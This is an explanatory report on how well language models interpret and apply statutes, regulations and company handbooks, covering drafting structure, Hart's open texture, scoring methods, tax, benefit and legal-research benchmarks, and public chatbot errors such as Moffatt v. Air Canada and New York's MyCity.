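# How Faithfully Language Models Interpret and Apply Institutional Rulebooks

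## What does applying a rulebook faithfully involve?

Tax offices, benefit agencies, insurers and employers decide most individual cases by applying written rules. A rulebook is any set of written rules that an institution must apply, whether a statute, a regulation or an internal policy. A provision is one numbered rule or clause within it. Researchers now test how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can apply rulebooks. Some call this skill deontic reasoning, which *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) defines as answering questions by applying explicit rules and policies to the facts of a case. Computing a tax bill under a statute is one example.

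Applying a rulebook faithfully means reaching the outcome the rules require, on the grounds they require. The grounds matter as much as the outcome. If an official rightly refuses a claim but cites the wrong provision, the claimant has nothing useful to appeal against, and the same mistake may lead the official to wrongly refuse the next claim.

### The parts of a rulebook

The text that decides a case is rarely all in one place. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives, puts the general rule first in its usual order, followed by exceptions, special rules for people whom the main rule affects differently, transitional rules, definitions and sometimes an effective date. Someone who stops reading after the general rule can easily get the wrong answer.

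A general rule normally has conditions, which are the facts that must hold before it applies. It often also has a threshold, which is the number at which the outcome changes. The exact wording of a threshold matters, because a household with exactly $2,000 qualifies under "at most $2,000" but not under "less than $2,000".

Defined terms are easy to overlook because they are often familiar words. Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for members of Congress and their staff, explains that a defined term keeps its statutory meaning wherever the definition applies, even if that meaning conflicts with everyday usage. House drafters use "means" for a closed list and "includes" for an open one. A gift is therefore not income if "income" means wages and pensions, but it might be if "income" includes them. Drafters also use "shall" for a duty and "may" for a permission. Readers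 often misunderstand "may not", which is a prohibition.

Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and cross-references link distant provisions. Company handbooks work the same way. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) around such documents. They describe how a procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4, a template in section 18 and a response time in section 9.

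Applying a rulebook faithfully also requires knowing which sources outrank others. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A US regulation also has the force of law, but an agency issues it under authority that Congress has delegated (Bowers and Sheffner, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, 2021). If the two conflict, the statute therefore prevails. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they interpret the law and plan to use their discretion, but it lacks the force of law (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Use of Guidance Documents*, 2021). An agency ordinarily has to let the public comment on a proposed regulation, but it can issue guidance with few formalities (*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, Yale Law Journal). An internal policy, such as a claims manual or a company handbook, directs the institution's own staff and cannot override the law.

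Provisions of equal rank can also conflict. Killion writes that courts try to reconcile them before concluding that the newer law implicitly repealed the older one. Drafters can specify in advance which provision takes priority with a "notwithstanding" clause, although courts read the broadest versions differently in different contexts. Companies handle changes and conflicts in their rules less formally. In some of the tasks that Panavas and colleagues built, an email from the handbook's author validly changes the procedure, and in two tasks the files include an outdated copy of the handbook.

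### From facts to a decision

American lawyers often divide legal reasoning into four parts: issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench*, a 2023 collection of 162 legal tasks by Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, largely follows this division. For benefits and similar casework, a finer division helps because so much can go wrong in the application step.

Take an invented benefit. A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most $2,000. A separate definition excludes the first $200 earned by each worker. The household has two workers, one earning $1,300 a month and the other $1,000. A faithful decision takes seven steps:

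1. Find the provisions. The income limit is easy to find, but the definition may sit forty pages away under a heading that never mentions this benefit.
2. Read them. "Each worker" attaches the exclusion to people, so one household can use it more than once.
3. Match the facts to the conditions. Two people have earnings, and both are workers.
4. Apply exceptions. Here that means taking $200 off each wage, which leaves $1,100 and $800.
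5. Combine or calculate. Countable income is $1,900.
6. Decide. The figure is under the limit and the household qualifies.
7. Give reasons, citing both the limit and the definition and showing the subtraction.

Missing the definition gives an income of $2,300, and applying the exclusion only once for the whole household gives $2,100. Both mistakes lead to a refusal, and neither is obvious from the outside because the arithmetic is correct and the refusal letter cites a real provision.

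Now suppose the wages were $900 and $800. The correct reading gives $1,300, the single exclusion gives $1,500, and ignoring the definition gives $1,700. The household qualifies under all three readings, so a test that checks only the outcome would pass them all. This is why Guha and colleagues score explanations separately from outcomes. They look for five kinds of error: a misstated rule, misstated facts, a wrong outcome, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. They also check that the explanation contains some analysis, because a model can restate the rule and the facts and give the right result without making an error or showing any reasoning. They are examining the decision's warrant, meaning the stated rules, facts and reasoning that support it.

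### Words with unclear edges

The household case has one right answer because it is clear how its terms apply to the facts. It would be harder to decide whether a lodger who shares the kitchen belongs to the household, or whether a teenager who babysits on Fridays is a "worker".

The standard account of such cases comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which deduction alone cannot resolve. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies, guided by some idea of what the law ought to be. Hart later called this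 feature of rules "open texture", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

Courts constantly face this problem. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes a 2024 US insurance appeal that depended on which jobs count as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and it described altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with planting, paths and fences among the examples. The definition is sensible, but someone must still decide whether the job in dispute fits it.

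Hart's critics also attacked the supposedly easy core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked Hart about local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He argued that nobody can apply a rule without some grasp of its purpose. His other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. The letter of the rule (what its words cover) applies only to the passenger, but its purpose (the problem it exists to solve) supports arresting only the man with the blanket.

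In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) finds the station example better than the truck example. One can argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, in which case the rule's letter and purpose don't conflict, but no argument about definitions changes the fact that the passenger in the station was asleep. Schauer also argues that the truck example counts against Fuller, because it has force only if the word "vehicle" already covers trucks before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. A memorial bed of poppies would not raise the same problem, since nobody would think the rule bars it.

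Schauer treats who may depart from a rule's letter as a matter of how formal a legal system chooses to be, and institutions face the same choice. An appeal court may be free to follow a rule's purpose where a claims clerk must follow its wording. Faithful application therefore depends partly on the role the rulebook gives the decision-maker. Benchmarks mostly avoid this difficulty. Guha and colleagues, for instance, restricted their tasks to questions with unambiguous answers, so a high score is evidence of how well a model handles the clear cases in Hart's core, but little evidence of how it handles the unclear cases in the penumbra.

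### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, and it can often state a rule from that training alone, but the rule may be out of date or made up. Researchers call invented or unfaithful output hallucination.

Supplying the rulebook itself is usually safer, but it has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once, including the question and its own answer. The handbooks in Panavas and colleagues' benchmark run from about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. Much larger collections call for retrieval, which means searching for relevant passages and giving them to the model before it answers. Retrieval can miss a necessary passage. A search for "income limit" might return the $2,000 provision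 but omit the definition, and the model would then reach a wrongful refusal even though its reasoning was valid.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files and databases over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says agents pursue goals that users often set in ordinary language, with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says an agent differs from a single exchange with a chatbot because it runs in a loop. The model plans a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which can change its approach.

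The harness is the software around the model. Some writers use that word only for the part that runs the loop and call the tool connections a scaffold, but "harness" can cover both. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the two words interchangeably. It also points out that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. This is easy to forget when reading a league table.

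The harness changes how a model reads rules. Dou and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, the prompt contains the entire statute and the model answers in a single pass. In the other, the statute is in a file, and the model searches it and opens parts of it as needed. The second arrangement lets a model look up the definition of "income" after reading the income limit, but the model still has to recognise that the word needs looking up.

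### How the scores work

Nearly every score compares a model's output with a reference answer, the answer a benchmark's creators treat as correct. Choosing that answer can involve judgment. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), which covers taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals, classifies each immigration appeal as either "accepted" or "dismissed". It counts cases sent back for a fresh decision as accepted.

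Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference. For dollar amounts, *DeonticBench* allows a difference of $1, so a tax bill that is off by $5 counts as wrong, just like one that is off by $5,000. Answers in an unusable form also count as wrong.

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can overstate how well a model applies rules when one answer is much more common. Only about 20% of the immigration appeals that *DeonticBench* collected had succeeded. If 20 of 100 appeals should succeed, a model that dismisses all 100 is 80% accurate but wrong in every case where the person should win.

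Macro-F1 exposes this. For each answer category, one first works out precision (how many of the model's answers in that category are right) and recall (how many of the true cases in that category the model caught). The category's F1 is then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average across categories. The model that always dismisses has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 on dismissals, for an F1 of about 0.89. On acceptances it scores 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 0.44. *DeonticBench* guards against the same problem a second way, by using equal numbers of accepted and dismissed appeals.

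Agents need a different measure because they take actions as well as answer questions. The strict pass rate is the share of attempts in which the agent met every requirement and did nothing forbidden. Panavas and colleagues' benchmark uses about 13 checks per task on average to confirm that the agent took the required actions and avoided prohibited ones, and failing any check fails the attempt. The checks cover the state of the files, mailboxes and calendars after the attempt. Anthropic illustrates why with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Such scoring differences are one reason results vary so widely between benchmarks.

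A single pass rate also doesn't show how consistent a system is. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row.

The same multiplication applies to the steps within one case. Suppose a case takes ten steps, a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it gets the whole case right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To get 95% of ten-step cases fully right, it would need roughly 99.5% accuracy on each step. The handbook tasks average about 17 reasoning steps, and at that length a system with 95% accuracy per step would get only about 42% of cases fully right.

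Independence is a simplifying assumption, and real errors tend to cluster in hard cases. The share of cases without errors would be 95% if all the errors fell in the same cases, but only 50% if no two errors shared a case. An early error can also cause later ones, though an agent that checks its work may catch it in time. Some errors don't change the outcome. For example, the household earning $900 and $800 qualifies even if the model misses the definition. So a system can reach the right outcome in well over 60% of cases while reaching it on the grounds the rules require in only 60%.

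## Can a model find and state the right rule?

A model working from memory does best with provisions that thousands of web pages repeat, because training does not leave it with a copy of each statute to consult. For an obscure provision, it may give a plausible section number that does not exist. It may also give wording from before an amendment or from another state, since fifty states legislate on the same subjects in similar language.

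A model that retrieves real text may still retrieve the wrong rule. For unemployment insurance, Alaska counts a business as an employer however briefly it employs someone, while the federal rule has a threshold of 20 weeks or $1,500 in pay. Alaska's rule is in a general definitions section, so a search for employers' duties could easily miss it.

Official codes also keep provisions that no longer apply. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Vermont. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text.) One paragraph of Vermont's statutes contains a wage test for extended unemployment benefits that covers only benefit years beginning between January 1988 and March 1993. The next paragraph contains the test that replaced it, so a model that overlooks the dates will state a rule that expired decades ago.

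Even the right text is easy to misread. When a Utah agency overpays someone through its own mistake, the law bars it from recovering attorney fees and costs. The claimant still has to repay the money, but a reader can mistake the bar on fees and costs for forgiveness of the debt. An agent that can search a statute file has more chances to find the right passage, but it can misread it in the same way.

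### Fifty versions of one law

Unemployment insurance is a good test of these skills because each state writes its own law within a common federal framework. About six lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months reviewing the states' laws, and the department publishes the results in about 200 pages of comparison tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a benchmark of about 3,700 questions.

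Hariri and Ho's experiments used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets claimants have state income tax withheld from their benefits. When one of the department's tables listed only the states with a particular feature, the researchers recorded "yes" for those states and "no" for the rest.

The researchers tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. The first three were their makers' cheaper models, and all five are now several generations old. For retrieval, they cut the states' unemployment statutes and regulations into passages of up to 1,000 tokens. They searched for the five passages closest to each question and gave the model the full sections that contained them.

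F1 in this study covers only the "yes" answers, so it measures how well a model identifies provisions that exist. The models averaged 0.48 from memory and 0.67 with retrieval, and the best pairing of model and search method reached 0.69. These scores are poor, because Afane and colleagues calculate that answering "yes" to every question would score 0.67.

Retrieval mainly reduced the number of missed provisions. Recall rose from 0.52 to 0.81, but precision rose only from 0.45 to 0.57. When the models had a passage on the right subject, they too often concluded that the state had the rule in question. Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Flash made the opposite error and answered "no" to almost everything. It found only 11% of the provisions, even though its 56% accuracy was the highest of the three models that Hariri and Ho tested that way.

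In one of its mistakes, Gemini reported a difference between Colorado and federal law that does not exist. Both define an employer partly by whether it had a worker on 20 days in a year, each in a different week, but Gemini gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for federal law. This error would have misled someone using the model to find where state law departs from federal law.

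Hariri and Ho also checked 30 answers by hand. The search had found the relevant section in 93% of them, but the model cited that section in only 73%. When it did, it answered correctly only 79% of the time. So about 58% of the answers (73% × 79%) were correct and cited the right section, though 30 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

### Checking every provision

Ordinary retrieval ranks passages by similarity to the question and keeps the top few. STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, takes a slower approach that suits the structure of legal codes:

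1. It splits a code into provisions and keeps track of which chapter and section each belongs to.
2. It attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that each one depends on.
3. It can apply a keyword filter, which saves computing time by discarding provisions that are unlikely to matter.
4. A language model then judges every remaining provision against the question.

The second step deals with the missed-definition problem by showing the model the definition alongside the provision that uses it. Afane and colleagues, some of whom helped build STARA, ran STARA on 1,647 LaborBench questions. They also tested the survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal research companies, sell for comparing laws across all fifty states.

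| System | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| STARA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Afane and colleagues say the ordinary-retrieval row shows the best earlier system, but its figures match the average in Hariri and Ho's study. The best accuracy in that study was 72% and the best F1 was 0.69, so STARA's lead before corrections is 11 or 12 points.

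The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. It named 21 states, beyond those the Labor Department had listed, as allowing food stamp debts to be deducted from unemployment benefits, and 20 of the 21 were wrong. Some of its errors came from applying laws on child support deductions to food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions that exist, and 12 of 24 answers changed when the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

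Part of Westlaw's trouble may have come from its interface, which accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. Neither company discloses how its tool searches, so it is hard to tell whether a given mistake came from the search or from the model's reading of the results.

STARA missed 69 provisions that the department had listed, and two questions accounted for 24 of them. The keyword filter threw out some provisions with unusual wording. STARA also searched only statutes, so it missed rules found elsewhere. Utah, Oregon and Nevada deal with part-time job searches in regulations or agency policy.

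### What the government's lawyers missed

STARA also gave 181 "yes" answers where the department's tables implied "no". The researchers checked each one against the statute and found STARA right in 135 cases. It misread the law in 44, often by relying on an expired provision still in the code, and cited the wrong state in the other two.

Some of the omissions could cost claimants money. The department listed financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving repayment of overpaid benefits. California's statute also allows a waiver when the claimant was not at fault and recovering the money would be unfair, and in some cases when the employer induced the overpayment. The tables omitted nine Michigan provisions across 31 questions. Afane and colleagues suggest that the lawyers overlooked provisions because states word the same idea differently and sometimes put it in definitions or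 cross-references.

Incomplete reference answers can make a better system score lower than a worse one. Suppose a test has 200 questions, the true answer to 100 of them is "yes", and the reference answers record only 80 of those. A perfect system would score 90% because it would lose marks on the other 20, while a system whose only mistakes were answering "no" to those 20 would score 100%. On LaborBench, the 135 omissions are about 8% of the questions, so a perfect system could have scored at most about 92% against the original tables.

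Correcting the answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The department's own tables also matched the corrected answers on about 92% of the questions. STARA took about 17 hours to survey fifty states on a batch of five questions, so it may already be useful for checking such tables. But nobody rechecked the provisions that both STARA and the lawyers had marked as absent, and any that do exist would lower both scores.

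The researchers fully rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the corrected comparison with the commercial tools is uneven. In a sample from three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms proved valid, as did 3 of Lexis's 8. If those rates held throughout, the corrections would add about four points to Westlaw's accuracy and two to Lexis's. Both tools would also lose points wherever they had reported no provision and one turned out to exist, and STARA would almost certainly stay well ahead.

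### From invented cases to incomplete research

Early studies of legal research by AI focused on fabrication. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked models checkable questions about US federal court cases, such as who wrote an opinion. Without a legal database to consult, the models hallucinated at rates that ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools that retrieve from legal databases. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers counted a real citation as a hallucination if the source did not support the claim.

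Those figures describe products from 2023 and 2024, but fabrication has continued to cause problems in court. Afane and colleagues cite a count of more than 400 cases worldwide involving citations or statutes that AI tools made up. Most of the reported incidents involved consumer chatbots.

More recent tests also measure whether the research is complete. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal research products with lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the AI systems equalled or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. The comparison used 200 questions on US law and included none of the market-leading legal products, according to the trade article *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

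Vals AI's newer test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), is much stricter. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the elements that each correct answer must contain, about nine on average. Agents can search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours per question. An answer that lacks any required element fails, even if everything in it is true.

On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 55.3%. The test has 208 questions, so that gap is a single question and the order of the top four means very little. Progress over the year is much clearer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 20.7%. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%.

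Vals AI fails an answer that misses any element, because an answer can read as sound while omitting a critical point. A score of 56% therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the legal statements were false. If errors on different elements were independent, a system that passed 56% of nine-element questions would get about 94% of the elements right. Vals AI reports that models often miss only one or two elements. The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it doesn't show whether a junior associate would do better.

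Vals AI has also published results by type of question for 14 earlier models, which passed 28.4% of questions overall. They passed 37.8% of questions on how regulations and agency guidance implement a statute, but only 26.4% of those on what a statute means. On questions about whether a rule was still good law or how it had changed over time, they passed 27.3%, slightly below their overall rate. They passed only 20.7% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. This was the lowest rate for any type, and every model did worse on these questions than on the others.

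A language model, GPT 5.4, grades the answers. Vals AI found that this grader agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for an average individual expert. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that scores 55% from one that scores 20%, but small gaps on the leaderboard may reflect grading noise.

### When the public gets the wrong rule

Lawyers are trained to check a citation before relying on it. Many members of the public who ask chatbots about the rules for bereavement fares, SNAP or Medicaid do not have this habit.

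The best-known dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, so the case is better evidence about who is liable for a misstated rule than about how often language models misstate one.

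New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used a language model, in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, but in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and announced plans to shut it down.

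Voting rules are also hard for chatbots. As ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains, the rules differ between states and often between counties, and they can change from one election to the next. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes early tests in which Meta's Llama 2 invented a rule that Californians could vote by text message, and expert reviewers rated about half of all the chatbots' answers inaccurate.

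A much larger test, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, took place before the November 2026 US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it covered 151,872 answers about voting and candidates, given by ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The test drew wide attention when McQue (2026) covered it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

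*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

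Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through its interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions. OpenAI argued that a separate experiment, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.

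Error rates also depend on whether researchers count omissions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Researchers at States United, a democracy group, found answers that were technically accurate but often incomplete, and that often relied on crowdsourced websites over official sources. An answer that gives the right polling hours but omits the identification requirement contains nothing false, but the voter may still be unable to vote.

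## Given the rules and the facts, how often does a model reach the right answer?

A language model can be given the right rule and still decide a case wrongly. To measure this, researchers give a model both the rules and the facts and ask only for the outcome. Scores vary widely. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored about 21 out of 100 on one set of such questions and 91 on another. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the cases and how much help they gave the model.

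### A tax test from 2020

Researchers have used one of these tests, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), since 2020. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, built it from nine sections of the US tax code on subjects such as tax rates, marital status, dependents and unemployment tax. They cut narrow provisions, such as those on employing sailors, and removed references to sections outside the nine.

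Each subsection has two short cases, one where it applies and one where it doesn't. A law professor checked these cases, which make up 276 yes-or-no questions. Pairs of them were then combined into 100 harder cases, where the question is how much tax somebody owes. A typical case is only four sentences long, but the rules depend heavily on each other. Thirty-four subsections explicitly cite another section, and 44 rely on another section without citing it.

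The language models of 2020 did little better than chance. Versions of Google's BERT scored between 48% and 55% on the yes-or-no questions, where giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Removing the statute from the input barely changed the scores, so the models were not using it. A program the researchers wrote by hand in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, got every case right. They concluded that straightforward use of a large language model would not solve the problem, and this remained true for about three years.

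### One case, step by step

In *DeonticBench*, Dou and colleagues print one of the tax-amount cases with its answer. Alice's husband died in February 2016. She has maintained the home she shares with their teenage son and has not remarried. In 2017 her gross income was $236,422, and she takes the standard deduction. That autumn she paid six people $5,012 each for farm work. The task is to calculate how much tax she owes for 2017.

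1. Find her filing status. A widow who maintains a home for a dependent child counts as a "surviving spouse" for the two years after the death. Alice can therefore use the rates for married couples who file jointly.
2. Take off the standard deduction, which is $6,000 for a surviving spouse.
3. Take off the exemptions, at $2,000 each for Alice and her son.
4. Work out taxable income: $236,422 − $10,000 = $226,422.
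5. Apply the rate table. Between $140,000 and $250,000, the tax is $35,928.50 plus 36% of everything above $140,000. Alice is $86,422 above that line, so her income tax is $35,928.50 + $31,111.92 = $67,040.42.
6. Add unemployment tax. The farm wages make Alice an employer, and she owes 6% of $30,072, or $1,804.32.
7. Add the two taxes, which gives $68,844.74. The reference answer drops the cents: $68,844.

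These are SARA's simplified rules, and a real 2017 return would come out differently.

The sixth step is easy to miss because the question is only how much tax Alice has to pay and doesn't mention employers. A model that skips the step answers $67,040. One that includes the farm wages but leaves out the son's exemption answers $69,565. Treating Alice as single gives the wrong rate table as well as the wrong deduction. Each of these mistakes produces a reasonable-looking answer that scores zero.

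### From a coin toss to three in four

The first large improvement came with GPT-3. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested it on 100 of the yes-or-no questions, and the best prompt got 71 right, compared with 59 for the best earlier system. Scores depended heavily on small changes in wording. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the best prompt's score from 71 to 65 but raised another's from 48 to 60. The paper left out the tax-amount cases because GPT-3 handled large numbers badly.

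GPT-3 also confused neighbouring provisions. In one case it correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother, but then applied the provision for fathers and mothers instead of the next line of the statute, which covers step-parents. Imperfect recall of the real tax code could have caused such mistakes, so the researchers also wrote short statutes full of invented words. In one, subsection (b) defined "soultratessly" and subsection (c) defined "parkinse", which included any "portle". GPT-3 restated both definitions correctly, but then applied subsection (b) instead of (c) to Alexis, who was a portle.

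When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it demonstrated the model on a tax case from SARA. The model answered $10,597.68, and the presenter treated this as a success. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) explains that the figure was wrong. OpenAI had apparently relied on SARA's own file, whose answers follow simplified statutes rather than the law in force. For the same reason, a benchmark score does not measure how well a model gives real tax advice.

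Two years later, models could handle the amounts too. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on all 100 of these cases and accepted only answers that were correct to the dollar. GPT-4.1 got 48 right, o3 got 56, DeepSeek-R1 got 74 and GPT-5 got 76. Training a model to reason at length before it answers made a large difference. DeepSeek V3, which shares a base model with R1 but lacks that training, got only 22. Having the model write a program for a solver raised o3's score to 75 but lowered GPT-5's to 53.

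Very small models score near chance even on the easier questions. In Wu, Yang and Murali's *Imprompt* (2026), three models from 2024 with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered 49% to 56% of the yes-or-no questions correctly when asked in ordinary language.

Counting right answers doesn't show how bad the wrong ones are, so Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each system's mistakes would cost a taxpayer. They charged the full amount of any overpayment, a 20% penalty on any serious underpayment, and $270, roughly what an average American spends on filing, whenever the system declined to answer. By this measure, o3 cost about $6,400 per return when it answered directly, compared with about $530 for GPT-4.1. Since o3 got eight more cases right, some of its errors must have been very large.

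They also tried asking the model twice and accepting the answer only if both attempts agreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 24 to 9. It still got 73 cases right, and the other 18 would have gone to a human. For a tax office or benefits agency, this reduction may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because staff can deal with a case that the system hands over but may never see a wrong answer that it accepts.

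Complete tax returns are harder than SARA's single questions. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in 81% of lines correctly but got only 32% of whole returns right, because an error on one line carries into the lines that depend on it. Models often made the trivial error of calculating the tax from percentages instead of using the official lookup table, which gives slightly different figures. More lenient scoring raised the share of correct returns to 52%. Models also made more serious mistakes, including on the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which have complicated eligibility rules.

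### What the hard subsets measure

*DeonticBench*, from April 2026, has 6,232 tasks drawn from SARA and three other areas of rules. Most of them (5,314) are yes-or-no questions about state housing law. Dou and colleagues had models answer directly, write a Prolog program that computes the answer, or write such a program after seeing one or two worked examples.

The main results cover only a hard subset of each area:

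| Area and measure | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best score | Best score when answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts (accuracy) | 100 | 35 | 44.4% (o3, program) | 41.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Airline baggage fees (accuracy) | 300 | 80 | 90.8% (o3, program with examples) | 37.8% (o3) |
| Tax, yes or no (macro-F1) | 276 | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct) | 70.0 |
| Immigration appeals (macro-F1) | 242 | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1, direct) | 71.5 |
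| Housing law (macro-F1) | 5,314 | 78 | 46.8 (GPT-5.1, program with examples) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

A separate run of GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, did slightly better on two of these, with 45.8% on tax amounts and 95.5% on airline fees. Such differences mean little because the subsets are so small. For example, the 95% confidence interval around o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%.

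To choose the hard tasks, the researchers ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each on every problem, asking for a Prolog program each time. A problem became a candidate if any of the six attempts failed. Human reviewers then removed the noisy or ambiguous candidates and kept those they considered difficult. Some of these went into the hard subsets and the rest back into the training data.

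The scores therefore come only from problems that at least one of the tested models had already answered incorrectly. This is a sensible and efficient way to compare strong models, but it badly understates how often they are right on ordinary cases.

Both o3 and GPT-4.1 score lower on SARA's hard cases than on the full set. Jurayj and colleagues found that, on all 100 tax-amount cases, o3 got 56% right when it answered directly and GPT-4.1 got 48%. On the 35 hard cases, Dou and colleagues report 33.5% and 18.8% for the same models. The comparison is approximate because the prompts and scoring differ slightly. If the figures were directly comparable, o3 would have got about two thirds of the other 65 cases right.

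The housing scores need even more caution. The hard subset holds only 1.5% of the housing questions, so scores on it are almost no evidence of how models would do on the other 5,236. Models that answered directly scored between 17 and 32, while random guessing would score near 50. A model that scores 20 on yes-or-no questions is reading the statutes in a way that consistently disagrees with the reference answers, rather than guessing.

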